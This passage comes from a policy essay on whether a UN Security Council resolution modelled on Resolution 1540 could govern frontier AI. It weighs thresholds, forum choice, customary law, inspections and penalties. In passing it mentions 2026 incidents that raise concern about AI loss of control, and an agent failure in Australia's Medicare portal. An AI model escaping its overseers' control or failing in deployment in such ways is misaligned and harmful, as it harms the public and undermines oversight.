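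In 2004 South Africa pointed out that the draft contained no list of controlled items, although hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics all handle materials that could be used in weapons. The problem would be worse for AI. An AI resolution without thresholds would leave each government to decide what counted as an advanced chip or a dangerous model. If the committee kept a list, every member would have to agree to each update, and a threshold could be out of date within a year.

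The United States and China already punish hacking and the theft of trade secrets, so they would have to change little. Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states would have to inspect shipments and vet the customers of data centres. This work would be useful and would give those states some protection too. Singapore supported resolution 1540 partly because a single attack with weapons of mass destruction could destroy a small country. But governments with no frontier developer would do most of the new work, to guard against misuse of models that American and Chinese companies had built.

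### Whether the Council is the right forum

Thomson's case for speed and authority also applies to AI. The Council is the only body in which the United States and China both sit and whose decisions bind every UN member. If the two agreed on a rule, neither would veto it, and it could take effect on the day of the vote, without ratification. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President George W. Bush first called for it. Council resolutions also have no withdrawal clause, so unless a resolution had an expiry date, a later American president could not end it without China's consent.

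A rule binding the United States and China would depend on their agreement, which they could write down anywhere. Taking it to the Council would let Britain, France and Russia veto it. A duty that neither country could leave would also matter less because neither could be punished for ignoring it. The Council would be most useful once both countries were already keeping the rule, because it could then extend the rule to the states where their companies rent computing power.

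For states without frontier developers, an agreement between Washington and Beijing is also a danger, because it could become a tool of the two leading powers. In the Council's September 2025 debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, according to the Stimson Center. They were speaking about AI in general, but their warnings would fit a resolution that kept advanced chips from poorer countries while the United States and China went on training frontier models. India made a similar point in 2004, saying that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries.

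Seven elected members could defeat such a resolution by abstaining. The prospect of too few votes ended the exemption from the Criminal Court in 2004, but the United States was then the only permanent member that cared strongly about it. Defying the United States and China together would be much harder. Algeria and Pakistan voted for resolution 1540 after criticising it, and many elected members today depend on one of the two powers for trade, loans or defence. Elected members could probably win only changes of wording, like those made to resolution 1540 in 2004.

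The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI, but that the Council's debates are still valuable. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, grows out of what states do and their belief that the law requires it. When governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the General Assembly and official reports, they make the opposite position harder to defend and prepare the ground for a treaty. The Center also wants regular briefings on AI and tracking of AI-related violations by the Council's existing expert panels.

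Customary law would be hard to apply to frontier developers, however. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that a new customary rule requires the practice of the states whose interests it especially affects. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China. A state that consistently objects to a rule while it is forming can also avoid being bound by it, and the American government has already told the Council that it rejects global governance of AI. Speeches about human control mostly concern weapons and military decisions, so they would create little duty for a company training a commercial model.

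In the 2025 debate, Russia said that Council work on AI would duplicate work in other bodies, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons. Russia has its own reasons to keep AI away from binding decisions, but states without that interest have argued something similar. Switzerland said in 2004 that binding duties on states should in principle come from treaties that every state can help write, and that the Council should legislate only in an emergency.

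In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil prefers to use existing UN agencies for technical standards and voluntary frameworks, and to leave some joint research to like-minded, technologically advanced countries. Nabil questions the idea of a single AI agency because private companies dominate AI more than they dominate nuclear energy, and because governments disagree far more about AI's long-term dangers than about the spread of nuclear weapons.

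These forums are fairer but less binding, because the General Assembly can only recommend and a treaty covers only the states that join it. Nabil's own example, the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, is discouraging. It imposed no duties, yet India and Russia were among the five states that voted against it, and China was among the eight that abstained. A coalition of willing states would reach agreement sooner, but if China or the United States stayed out, it would lack one of the two countries it most needed. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the objection that loss of control is too speculative to regulate.

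### Signs of credibility

Governments judging an AI resolution could look first at whether the states that drafted it had accepted the same duties. They would need to check the numbered paragraphs and definitions, since a preamble imposes no duties. A training limit would have to cover companies that act with their government's approval. Equal wording could still produce an unequal result if the limit froze everyone at their present level, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. A freeze on frontier training today would leave the American lead in place and prevent developers elsewhere from lawfully catching up.

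Opening their own facilities to inspection would give stronger evidence of American and Chinese commitment than a promise. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden only their own industries. The offer did not cover weapons, and the agency has inspected few American sites. A comparable AI offer would let inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia before they asked to see one in Malaysia, and it would be more convincing if the inspectors chose the site.

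A third sign would be what Washington and Beijing reported about their own companies' failures. Australians learned of the Medicare portal incident from their own prime minister, about three months after it happened. If the American government were the first to disclose the next such case, and released the agent's logs, other states would have some reason to trust its reports. China has yet to publish a comparable account of a failure by a Chinese developer.

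Penalties would be the hardest test of credibility, because they would have to take effect without the votes of the countries that wrote the rules. The UN Charter already contains a small penalty of this kind. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the loss. At the end of 1999 the United States paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote. But in 1964 the Soviet Union reached the limit after refusing to pay for peacekeeping, and it threatened to leave the UN if it lost its vote. The Assembly held almost an entire session without formal votes to avoid applying the rule, and in August 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce it.
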